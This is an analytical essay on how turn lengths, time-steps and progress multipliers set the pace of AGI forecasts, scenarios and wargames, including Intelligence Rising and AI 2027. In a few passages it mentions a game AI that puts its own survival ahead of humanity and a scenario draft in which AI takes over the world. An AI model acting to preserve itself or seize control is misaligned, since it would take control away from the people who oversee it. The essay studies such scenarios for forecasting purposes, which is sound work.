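# How turn lengths, time-steps and speed multipliers set the pace of AGI forecasts and wargames

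## What sets the pace in a forecast, a scenario or a wargame

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Nobody knows when it will arrive or how quickly AI will improve afterwards, so researchers, companies and governments explore the question through numerical forecasts, written scenarios and wargames. Their makers choose a start date and an end date, divide the time between them into steps, and decide how much AI improves in each step. These choices set the pace, which is the amount of AI progress per unit of time in the imagined world. Sometimes the makers have good technical reasons for their choices, and sometimes they are working within practical limits, such as having the players for only one afternoon.

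### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that gave a median date of 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a rough threshold, which is that the AI's lead over the best professional in a field is twice that professional's lead over the median one. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. It could last months or decades, and much of the disagreement about AI's future is about how long it will last.

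An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds the research further. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. In a passage quoted in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Later definitions differ on whether the term implies a particular speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for a loop of AI building better AI that results in exponential growth. Of these two definitions, only the first specifies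 a pace, because exponential growth can be slow, as when a quantity doubles every ten years.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into the daily work of firms, governments and armed forces. It can lag far behind capability. A model that could do a hospital's paperwork changes little until the hospital buys it, checks it and reorganises its staff around it.

### Three formats and the people who use them

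A quantitative forecast predicts events by giving dates or probabilities. Some forecasts extend a trend. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* uses the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete to estimate when an AI will outperform the best engineer at a leading company. It explicitly excludes large catastrophes, slowdowns by governments or the companies themselves, and serious supply chain disruptions, any of which could delay that date. Other forecasters poll experts, though Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, points out that a survey records what people think but not why.

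A written scenario describes one possible future, either as a chronicle of events in order or as a snapshot of a single moment. Planners use scenarios mainly to prepare for futures that are plausible without being likely, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Their example is the oil company Shell, which planned this way and came through the 1973 oil crisis better than its rivals. The formats can overlap, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, which accompanies a story, *AI 2027*, that contains the same milestones.

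In a wargame, people make decisions and then face the consequences. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines it as a model of warfare, built on a scenario, in which the players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. NATO's own handbook calls for decisions, feedback and some friction from the game's rules. A wargame need not be about war. A tabletop exercise is a lighter version that a single facilitator can often run, and a booklet on a UK Government wargaming hub places it between a guided discussion and a full adversarial wargame. Here, "wargame" includes tabletop exercises. Designers use these games to train people or to analyse a problem. The games are poorly suited to prediction because, as the UK Ministry of Defence warns, they can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

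Three groups work with these formats. AI-safety forecasters, such as the AI Futures Project, estimate when AI might automate its own development and what could go wrong if it did. National-security analysts study how governments, armed forces and rivals would act as AI advances, often through exercises and wargames. Economists and others study how long organisations take to put a new technology to use.

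### Scenario time and the four settings

Scenario time is the time that passes in the imagined world, not the hours people spend playing, reading or computing. The two can be very different. A 1905 British wargame of a war between France and Germany took five months to play. Before the ground war of 1991, American planners gamed the war against Iraq several times, and the whole war took two turns. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about a race to advanced AI, report almost 200 hours of play across 43 games, an average of four to five hours per race.

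Wargame designers need scenario time to pass so that players face the consequences of their decisions. The designer chooses how much time passes in each turn. The UK Ministry of Defence lists turn length as one of many design choices, along with the number of players and the size of the map, and its examples range from real time to cycles of months or even years.

Every forecast, scenario and wargame needs a start date, which determines what AI can already do and which laws, budgets and leaders are in place. Kokotajlo and Lifland start their takeoff forecast in March 2027 with an AI that outperforms the best human coder, so the arrival of that AI is an assumption of the forecast.

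A scenario or game may end at a calendar date or at an event. A scenario that stops in 2030 cannot include a superintelligence that arrives in 2035, and its readers may conclude that none is coming. A game that has to end with superintelligence must reach it in the time available for play.

A forecast, scenario or wargame divides the time between its start and end into steps, such as turns in a game, entries in a chronicle or time-steps in a computer model. The last setting is how much progress AI makes in each step. A designer can fix this with a rule ("one level per turn"), leave it to a facilitator's judgement, or compute it from an equation.

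The arithmetic that connects them is short. If AI has to pass *N* milestones, passes *p* of them in each step, and each step covers a length of time *L*, the whole passage takes

*T* = (*N* ÷ *p*) × *L*.

The pace is *p* ÷ *L*. Doubling the progress per step has the same effect on it as halving the step.

### Four milestones at two speeds

Suppose a designer wants a game with four milestones: an AI that can replace a junior programmer, an AI that can replace a senior researcher, an AI that can run a whole laboratory, and superintelligence. AI reaches one of them at the end of each turn. Play starts in January 2027.

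| Milestone | With two-year turns | With three-month turns |
|---|---|---|
| Junior programmer | January 2029 | April 2027 |
| Senior researcher | January 2031 | July 2027 |
| Whole laboratory | January 2033 | October 2027 |
| Superintelligence | January 2035 | January 2028 |

The passage takes eight years in one version and one year in the other, though players go through the same four turns with the same rules. The designer has made no argument about algorithms, chips or data.

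The turn length still implies a technical claim about how fast AI advances. Training a frontier model can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. A three-month turn therefore has room for about one training run, so in the fast version each run, or an improvement to an existing model, must deliver a whole milestone. A two-year turn would have room for several runs and perhaps for better hardware, which depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

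A legislature can do much more in the slow version than in the fast one. American voters elect the House of Representatives every two years, so in the slow version they do so four times before superintelligence arrives, and they choose a president twice. A committee can hold hearings on the first milestone, the House and Senate have two years to pass a bill before the second, and an agency can spend the following turn writing the rules. In the fast version, the Congress that takes its seats in January 2027 is still sitting at the end. Between one milestone and the next, it has time for an emergency hearing and possibly a short bill, if somebody has already drafted one. Otherwise, the government has to act with the powers it holds on the first day. If the fast version started in January 2028 instead, a presidential election would fall between its third and fourth milestones.

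A defence ministry with two years between milestones gets two annual budgets. It can begin to buy a system, train the first units and revise its doctrine before the next milestone. With three months, it can move staff, restrict access to its networks and extend existing contracts. It would not have time to study the problem in the usual way, with a wargame. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a full-scale wargame takes from months to a year or longer to plan, so superintelligence might arrive before a game commissioned at the first milestone could be played.

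Players of the fast version will probably conclude that governments cannot keep up and must prepare in advance. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion, that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. But they use evidence about automation and the returns to research to argue that such speed is possible, while the players' only basis for it is the game's turn length.

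A designer could shorten the turns without speeding up AI by cutting the progress per turn in proportion. With three-month turns and an eighth of a milestone in each, superintelligence again takes eight years, but the game then lasts 32 turns, and few groups of officials will sit through that many. So in practice, short turns tend to go with fast AI.

### A pace put in and a pace that comes out

The designer of the four-milestone game chose its pace as an input, and play did not change it. A pace is an output when it follows from other inputs that the makers have separate reasons for choosing.

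In the British game of 1905, for example, the time needed to ship the army across the Channel depended on how many ships were available. The Admiralty had expected to need 42 vessels and seven days, but transports were so scarce in the game that only 22 were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days.

One can tell the two kinds of pace apart by changing one setting, keeping the others fixed, and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the four-milestone game, halving the turn length halves the time to superintelligence, because that time is just four turn lengths. But if the players agree on a treaty between the second and third milestones whether a turn stands for three months, one year or two years, something other than the turn length is producing the treaty.

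The UK Ministry of Defence describes a business game that FMC Corporation, which built armoured vehicles, ran at the end of the Cold War to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. Its team found that a different partner would serve the company better. The head of the company disliked this answer and had the game repeated several times with different base assumptions, but the answer stayed the same.

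Mathematical models are easier to test than wargames because they can be rerun without gathering the players again. In the analysis that Chan and colleagues report, what happens once AI has fully automated AI research depends on a number called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and fades because of diminishing returns if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If the number stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The tenfold rise is an output of the model, not an input, but it would vanish if the true number were 0.9, and Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial.

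The choice of growth equation also affects the pace, though it is easy to overlook. In the equation economists commonly use, capability *A* grows at a rate of *kAʳ*, and any power *r* above 1 sends *A* to infinity at a definite date. Modellers take the infinity as a sign that the equation stops applying before then. Ord uses *A* log *A* instead, which still makes *A* outgrow every exponential but keeps it finite at every date. He also examines the generation time, the length of one round of AI building better AI, which works much like a turn length. If it stays fixed, capability cannot reach infinity by any finite date, however fast the gains per round increase. The same limit applies to a wargame with turns of constant length when each turn stands for one round.

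The framing of a survey question can also change the answer. The AI Futures Project notes that results in the 2023 survey of AI academics differed hugely depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability.

The test is harder to run on a wargame. Players choose differently each time and chance plays a part, so one rerun with shorter turns cannot isolate the effect of turn length. That takes several games, which require money and officials' time.

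A conclusion that changes with a setting may still be true. A designer who picks three-month turns may have based the choice on a careful forecast, and then the forecast is the thing to examine. The game cannot serve as further evidence that the forecast is right.

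## How turn length sets the pace in AGI wargames

Two tabletop games about AGI have each run more than 30 times, and their designers have explained many of their choices in print. Each turn stands for two years in *Intelligence Rising*, the race game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues facilitate, and for a few months in the AI Futures Project's exercise. In *Intelligence Rising*, the players' research moves AI forward once per turn, so longer turns slow AI progress. AI in the AI Futures exercise follows the dates in a forecast, so longer turns give players fewer chances to act before the next advance but don't change the speed of AI progress.

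### What happens in a turn

Players of *Intelligence Rising* usually form four teams, which represent the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. They begin each turn by negotiating. Each team then chooses two "policy actions", which can be almost anything its players think their government or company could do, and divides its AI researchers among projects. The American team might offer more visas to AI researchers while the Chinese team invests in chip factories and Alphabet opens laboratories in Europe and Africa. The teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. The facilitator tells the players how the world has changed before the next turn begins.

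Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players, allows about 30 minutes for a round and ten minutes for the first one. If a round represents two years, the White House players have ten minutes in the first round to set policy for half a presidential term. The shortage of time matters most at the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races often lead to last-minute negotiations between the United States and China, that these usually fail under time pressure, and that hasty agreements often break down in the closing minutes. Real diplomats would have up to two years for the same talks. Some of those failures may therefore result from the game's time limit, which a facilitator could test by giving the last turn an extra hour.

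Jumping two years at a time also delays every response. Suppose a company's players develop automated propaganda, one of the capabilities in the game. The American team hears about it in the facilitator's update and can spend an action on it in the next turn. But the companies assign their researchers in that turn too, so they have finished another round of research by the time the response takes effect. The delay is one turn, however long a turn lasts. If turns last three months, that is roughly the time an agency might need to draft an emergency rule. If they last two years, the designer is assuming that a government cannot respond until the companies have done another two years of research.

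Two-year turns suit a game in which players have to see several generations of AI in an afternoon. A crisis exercise needs much shorter turns. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, designed by the research institute RAND, the second turn takes place about one week of game time after the first.

### *Intelligence Rising*

Early games had looser rules than later ones. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early games of four to eight turns, each standing for one or two years, so a game could cover four to 16 years. The facilitator decided how technology advanced, relying on a "world model". In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, press reports that somebody had built AGI, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars.

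Later versions have a technology tree, which shows the advances players must make before attempting others. In the online version, the tree has four levels and two lanes, one for language and one for AI that learns by trial and error. The top level leads either to AGI or to a set of specialised AI services that together could transform society as much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call both "radically transformative AI" and report that more than one team often develops it on the final turn. According to the briefing slides, a game lasts four to six rounds. At two years per round, AI developed on the final turn arrives eight to 12 years after the start.

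A team may not advance a level on the tree every turn, because research depends on dice. Under the 2020 rules that Avin and colleagues describe, a team rolls one die for each unit of research talent on a project, and a five or a six is a success according to the Intelligence Rising slides. If one success is enough to reach the next level, a team with three units of talent has a 70% chance of advancing each turn and needs an average of 5.7 turns, or about 11 years, to climb four levels. A team with six units has a 91% chance and needs an average of 4.4 turns, or just under nine years. Doubling the talent therefore shortens the climb by less than a quarter, while cutting the turn from two years to three months would shorten it by seven-eighths.

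Talent can also grow. In an example from the slides, a team that develops a general language model gains a unit of talent, which helps its later research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say companies favour such projects. The rules therefore contain a small version of the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion, but each turn still covers two years however good the AI becomes.

Another advantage of research is that it doesn't use up either of a team's two actions. The Intelligence Rising slides require every team to assign all its researchers every turn, and players can assign them to safety or products. A government that wants to regulate a company has to use one of its actions, which leaves one for everything else, including the economy, Taiwan and the next election.

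Elections come every second turn, so a game of four to six turns has two or three. A die roll decides the winner, and the facilitator takes account of circumstances such as unemployment or foreign interference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count elections among the main sources of disruption in their games. American teams often use their actions to try to win the next election, and a new president from the other party may abandon the previous president's agreements. Only long turns could have produced this finding, since a game of four to six three-month turns would include at most one presidential election.

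The facilitators also keep a score for global stability. It starts at 7 out of 10 and typically drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, after about eight years of scenario time. If it reaches zero, everybody loses. The facilitators attribute the fall mainly to unaddressed problems from AI and to hostile moves between the United States and China, and they conclude that slow policymaking nearly always reduces stability.

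Avin and colleagues listed the "sped-up timeline" among their game's limitations and told players about this bias in every debrief. They acknowledged that experts disagree about how soon advanced AI might arrive. They chose a fast timeline partly because they said they couldn't realistically stage the politics of 2050 or 2100. Fast progress also made the game more dramatic and suited role-play, which they think works best for large and uncertain changes. They also argued that decision-makers need to prepare in case AI does transform society within a few decades.

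Their choice of method also favoured fast progress. Drawing on the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, they list "large changes expected" as one of the conditions for using role-play, because forecasters can extrapolate small changes from current or past examples. A designer who takes this advice has little reason to build a game in which AI improves slowly. To support role-play, they cite experiments in which people who acted out the roles of the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who merely imagined themselves in the other side's place. This is a reason to trust a game about how rivals might react to fast AI progress, but the experiments don't show how fast AI will improve.

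After 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues again explained why they had set progress faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to come away thinking AI might advance faster than they had expected. A faster pace also kept the geopolitical situation familiar throughout the game, they added in a footnote. They did not intend at the time to persuade players that the pace was accurate, but later found, "to our chagrin", that it had been more accurate than they expected. They judged the technology tree from 2020 to be a surprisingly reasonable model of progress up to 2024, though they noted that the game missed some things, such as the leading role of start-ups.

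The three designers' change of mind deserves some weight, since they were admitting that their own forecasts had been too slow. But they were judging their own game, and they compare the tree with events only in general terms, without scoring it level by level. Four years is also just two turns. They describe the generative AI of 2024 as only the beginning of "transformative" AI, well short of the top of the tree, so the record to 2024 couldn't show how quickly AI would advance through the upper levels, where most of the game's wars and broken treaties happen.

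### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project starts its game much later in the development of AI. According to its *About Us* page, play begins in April 2027 of its *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best human engineer, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. China has stolen it and is running its own version. The exercise takes four hours and works for eight to 14 people. The organisers have run it more than 30 times, and most runs end with superintelligence.

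They chose April 2027 because it is the last point in their scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before a company automates research engineering, and that no AI company's security is likely to become good enough to stop China in the near future. After that point, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves, so the players' decisions start to matter.

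That is a sensible reason for starting a four-hour game there, but it means that governments begin without having made any major intervention. Players can't try a licensing law in 2025 or a treaty in 2026. *Intelligence Rising* provides some evidence that they might have wasted the chance. Its government teams have several turns before the most advanced AI arrives, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that they mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were trying to automate large numbers of jobs. This partly supports the organisers' assumption, though these players had only two actions per turn and may have spent them on whatever was most urgent.

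In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes a wargame in which he played the AI. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and AI advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, in which superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. Dice determined the AI's values, and in Adler's run they produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler presents the speed as a premise and says the exercise is meant to help people handle rapid AI development "if it does happen".

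The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, and the exercise itself runs at the scenario's speed. Players' decisions may well have suggested how a government or company would behave in the story, but games that run on the story's dates cannot confirm those dates.

Later games have used different settings. In the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listed by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the game starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as its company's best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. Turns still take about 30 minutes but cover one to three months of game time, and a session lasts three to four hours.

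The new start date puts the game in an American election year. If turns last three months, the presidential election of November 2028 falls in the fourth, and players have to decide whether the president would risk unpopular measures before the vote. If they last one month, the election falls in the eleventh, which a four-hour session wouldn't reach. In the version that starts in April 2027, superhuman AI arrives before the election year begins.

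### Actions per milestone

A player experiences the speed of AI mainly through how much they can do before the next advance. If a team has *a* actions in a turn and AI passes *p* milestones, the team has

*a* ÷ *p* actions per milestone.

Turn length doesn't appear in this formula. In a game like *Intelligence Rising*, where AI advances turn by turn, a designer can shorten the turn from two years to two months without changing how many actions the players have.

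Turn length does matter when AI follows a timetable. If AI passes *r* milestones a year and a turn lasts *L* years, then *p*, the number of milestones per turn, is *rL*. A team with *a* actions per turn gets *a* ÷ (*rL*) actions per milestone, so doubling the turn length halves the number of actions it can take per milestone.

The table applies this to both games. The figures for *Intelligence Rising* assume that AI reaches the top level in the last of four to six rounds, and count each level as a milestone. The figures for the AI Futures exercise cover the nine months from April to December 2027 and count three milestones after the superhuman coder, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do in their takeoff forecast. The Montréal listing gives no limit on actions, so the table uses the *Intelligence Rising* limit of two per round to make the games comparable.

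| | *Intelligence Rising* | AI Futures, three-month rounds | AI Futures, one-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds until the most advanced AI | 4 to 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Scenario time | 8 to 12 years | 9 months | 9 months |
| Actions per team per year | 1 | 8 | 24 |
| Actions per team per milestone | 2 to 3 | 2 | 6 |

A government has about a decade in *Intelligence Rising* and nine months in the AI Futures exercise, but with three-month rounds it gets about the same number of actions per milestone in both. Players may well leave both games with the impression that AI moved faster than they could govern it. In the AI Futures exercise, they have good reason to think so if the forecast is right, because few governments could make eight major decisions about AI in a year. In *Intelligence Rising*, the impression comes much more from the limit on actions, since the American government makes only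 one policy move a year.

Moving from three-month to one-month rounds triples the number of actions per milestone, while AI advances as fast as before. Players who had time only to react might have time to negotiate, see the other side cheat and respond. But nine half-hour rounds take four and a half hours, which is longer than the advertised session, so the organisers would have to make each round shorter than half an hour or use longer time-steps for part of the game.

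The same arithmetic helps explain the fall in global stability. Suppose AI creates three new problems every turn, and governments have enough actions to deal with two. One problem remains after the first turn and four remain after the fourth, whether those turns cover one year or eight. Concluding that governments are too slow also requires evidence that they could handle only about two problems in the time a turn represents. That limit seems plausible for a three-month turn but doubtful for a two-year one, because real governments have legislatures, agencies and courts working at the same time.

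Gruetzemacher and colleagues set the limit to make attention scarce, as it is for a real president, who may have few chances in a term to push through something big. Policy actions are also open-ended, so a team can use one to create a whole agency or propose a treaty. The same limit applies to the companies, but their main business, AI research, doesn't count towards it.

The designers also say they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments that didn't act early. Because the rules make a passive government fall behind, 43 games in which this happened are no evidence that it would happen in reality. How often players choose to be passive is more informative, because the rules let a government team regulate in the first turn. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, yet government teams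 were still usually reactive. A version with four actions per turn could show whether they would plan ahead if they could do more each turn.

### Whether the facilitator can overrule the pace

To some extent these settings are only a starting point, because the facilitator can change the pace when the players do something that ought to affect it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say their game requires significant judgement on the spot, and its outcomes include several kinds of slowdown. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports slows the American companies' research. Players can also agree to pause before AGI, which often leads to a better ending. However, in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, somebody commonly cheated. Teams seldom choose to wait on their own. Facilitators offered the option of delaying the most advanced AI in almost every game,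 but imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it.

Facilitators can also speed AI up. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention that a research breakthrough may come from a team or from the facilitator, who introduces it as an independent discovery. When the American team tries to nationalise a company, however, the facilitator may require further dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a court challenge. Each ruling is reasonable, but together they can help companies and delay governments.

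A facilitator who overrules the game's pace has to choose another, and will usually base it on their own view of AI. The three facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* helped design the game and acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They recruit new facilitators through their professional networks. The facilitator in Adler's game came from the *AI 2027* team. Facilitators like these know the subject well, but they are unlikely to disagree much with the pace their colleagues chose.

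Game masters also have very little time to think. *The Endgame*, an AGI game for about 40 players by D. Scott Phoenix, has three rounds, no limit on actions and a game master who decides what happens. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer who played in a test says players could simply declare that their company was releasing a new model. The three players who represented the public grumbled for two rounds and attempted something like a coup in the last, which the game never resolved. A commenter on the essay, who had also played the AI Futures exercise, said *The Endgame* lasted an hour and a half and wished that both games depended less on the game master's quick, improvised decisions. At that length, each round lasts about half an hour, which leaves little more than two minutes for each team of about three, even if the game master does nothing else. The game master's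 time therefore limits how many actions can take effect, even though the rules don't.

Slowing AI down also means the game needs more rounds. If a facilitator halves the pace of a four-round game, AI gets only halfway up the tree by the end of the session, and the players miss the later stages they came to play. Announcing that the next turn covers four years instead of two would be easier and would slow AI in game years, but each team would still have two actions per turn, so governments would look just as overwhelmed. To help them, the facilitator has to let teams do more per turn or hold back the next level of AI.

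Nobody has yet compared these options across a series of games. The core rules of *Intelligence Rising* stayed largely the same over the 43 games. The facilitators completed a record form for only 17 of them, so much of the evidence comes from memory. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" to some games, based on research into governing advanced AI. Those games might have shown whether governments keep up better when players have policies to build on, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left them out of their analysis.

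## Month-by-month scenarios and their shrinking time-steps

A facilitator can slow a wargame during play if it seems to be moving too fast. A chronicle has no players, so its author decides what happens, how long it takes, and the time-step, which is the scenario time each entry covers. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the time-step shrinks from about four months to one month just as AI begins to improve quickly.

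### Writing forwards

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on short stories about the future. He described 2022, took that description as given, asked what would follow in 2023, and continued year by year to 2026. He argued that most authors instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it.

At several points the next event seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of a better one and moved on. The method also led him to questions he would otherwise have missed. He told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he only thought about how chatbots would come to describe themselves when he reached that part of the story.

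The *AI 2027* team also wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. When they wrote the second draft they knew where the first had gone, so they were no longer writing entirely forwards. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending at first, but they added a second one to show a more hopeful outcome.

A slow takeoff is harder to write forwards than a fast one because it has more years to fill, and each has to follow from the one before. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo quoted Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to describe the world in every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write a consistent path "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff".

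### From years to months

*What 2026 looks like* has one entry per year. *AI 2027* has five entries for mid-2025 to the end of 2026, then one for each month of 2027. Its two endings split off after October. The word counts below are approximate and leave out the explanatory boxes in *AI 2027*.

| | Entries | Entries per year | Words per entry | Words per month of scenario time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
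| *What 2026 looks like*, 2022 to 2026 | 5 | 1 | 840 | 70 |
| *AI 2027*, mid-2025 to December 2026 | 5 | about 3 | 380 | 100 |
| *AI 2027*, January to October 2027 | 10 | 12 | 480 | 480 |

A month of 2027 gets more than four times as many words as a month of 2025 or 2026. Most of the extra detail comes from dividing the year more finely, since the monthly entries are only about a quarter longer than the ones before them and much shorter than the yearly entries of 2021.

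Kokotajlo used yearly steps even though he expected AGI soon. In a later note on the 2021 essay, he explained that his median date for AGI had been around 2029, and that AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. He found the takeover difficult to write about and published the story without it. In a launch post for the AI Futures Project, he said he had "chickened out". He suspected that many readers who expected AGI to take more than 20 years had found the story plausible without realising what came next. A single entry for 2027 would have had to cover both the start of takeoff and the takeover. When he returned to that year in *AI 2027*, the scenario covered it in 12 entries.

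### What fits into a month

A yearly entry can include slow events. In the 2021 essay, the largest models of 2023 take a year to train. The chip shortage eases in 2024 because manufacturers have had time to build factories, and political campaigns use AI in the months before a presidential election. By 2026 several countries have regulated AI propaganda, though their rules are patchy.

The monthly entries of *AI 2027* mostly describe events that can happen in a month, such as a theft, a briefing or a leak to a newspaper. Slower events don't always fit the schedule. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, creates a model named Agent-3 in March, but the April entry reports what its staff learn "after months of testing".

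Government officials appear often, but they mainly use powers they already have. After China steals a model in February, the president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks. In May, officials speed up security clearances for employees, who have two months to get them. Rival companies ask for regulation in July, but the president already backs OpenBrain. Congress first appears in October, when it issues subpoenas. The scenario includes no court rulings, and 2027 has no regular federal election.

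The short time-step doesn't explain all of this. The entry for late 2026 spans the midterm elections but leaves them out. The 2021 essay used yearly steps and still misjudged how fast institutions would act. Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he also put the American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, when they actually arrived in 2022.

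In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything during 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, each monthly entry would cover five months.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Date at a fifth of the speed | What else would happen then |
|---|---|---|---|
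| Officials debate AGI and tighten security | May 2027 | September 2028 to January 2029 | A presidential election and inauguration |
| Rival companies ask for regulation | July 2027 | July to November 2029 | Five months in which Congress could hold hearings |
| A leak turns the public against OpenBrain | October 2027 | October 2030 to February 2031 | Midterm elections |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | August to December 2031 | The run-up to the 2032 primaries |

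The technical plot could stay mostly the same, with the same models arriving in the same order. But the political plot would need rewriting, because one president would respond to the theft and another to the leak, which could come only weeks before voters chose a new House of Representatives. At five times the speed, by contrast, each entry would cover about six days. Superintelligence would arrive by mid-March 2027, and the two-month deadline for security clearances would span most of the story.

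### The case for smaller steps

The best argument for monthly entries is that more happens in each month. The authors track this with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so a four-month entry contains six months of software progress at the human rate. The multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and 50 in September. If it holds for the whole month, the June entry contains ten months of progress by the same measure and the September entry more than four years. To limit each entry to six months of progress, the authors would have to divide September into steps of less than four days. (Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because computing power keeps growing at its normal rate.)

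By these numbers, monthly steps are, if anything, too coarse. But the numbers come from the same forecast as the story. Someone who expected a multiplier of 2 throughout 2027 could cover the year in four quarterly entries, each with six months of progress.

The steps also get smaller as the authors become less certain. The authors call their forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, partly because they could extrapolate existing trends. Weather forecasters, by contrast, forecast tomorrow by the hour and next week by the day. The monthly headings help readers follow the order of events, but they make the least certain part of the forecast look the most precise.

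In the ending where the race continues, the entries stay monthly until December 2027 and then cover a whole year each, even though AI is transforming the economy by then. The amount of change therefore doesn't determine the time-step. If it did, the smallest steps would come after superintelligence. The authors may have wanted the most detail for the period when people could still affect the outcome. They also admit that predicting the strategy of AI more capable than people is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

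Monthly entries also push a writer to supply monthly events. A real laboratory can spend a month waiting for a training run and learn very little, which makes a dull chapter. Some developments in AI 2027 are undramatic. April's safety tests are inconclusive, and in May the news of Agent-3 spreads only slowly through the government. But every month has some development that matters to the plot, and a reader can't tell which ones followed from the forecast and which were added to fill a gap.

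Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks real-world inertia will delay any complete transformation of society. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article, also quotes him as saying that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen. His point about inertia applies more to the spread of AI through society than to OpenBrain's research. Most of that research takes place inside the company and could still be fast if OpenBrain already had enough chips and electricity.

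### One path through a wide forecast

The two endings of *AI 2027* share a single path up to October 2027, so readers can compare a race with a slowdown after that, but not a fast takeoff with a slow one. The forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with the story covers a much wider range of dates. It assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gives a median date and an 80% interval for each later milestone.

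| Milestone | Story | Median forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The story stays close to the medians until its last step, which takes one month instead of the five between the median dates. That difference is small in such an uncertain forecast. Leaving out the interval around the medians obscures much more. Every simulated future has a superhuman coder in March 2027, yet at least one in ten still has no superintelligence in 2100. The starting date was uncertain too, since Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out.

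Writing a story forwards can make it too fast. Suppose a takeoff has four steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking a year. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will produce a four-month takeoff. But all four steps take a month only 13% of the time, and the median takeoff lasts 26 months. If a year were the likelier outcome for each step, the same writer would produce a four-year takeoff, which would be too slow.

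The dates in *AI 2027* resemble the first case. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A step can be delayed by decades but can't take less than zero time, so a forecaster's most likely date will often be earlier than the median.

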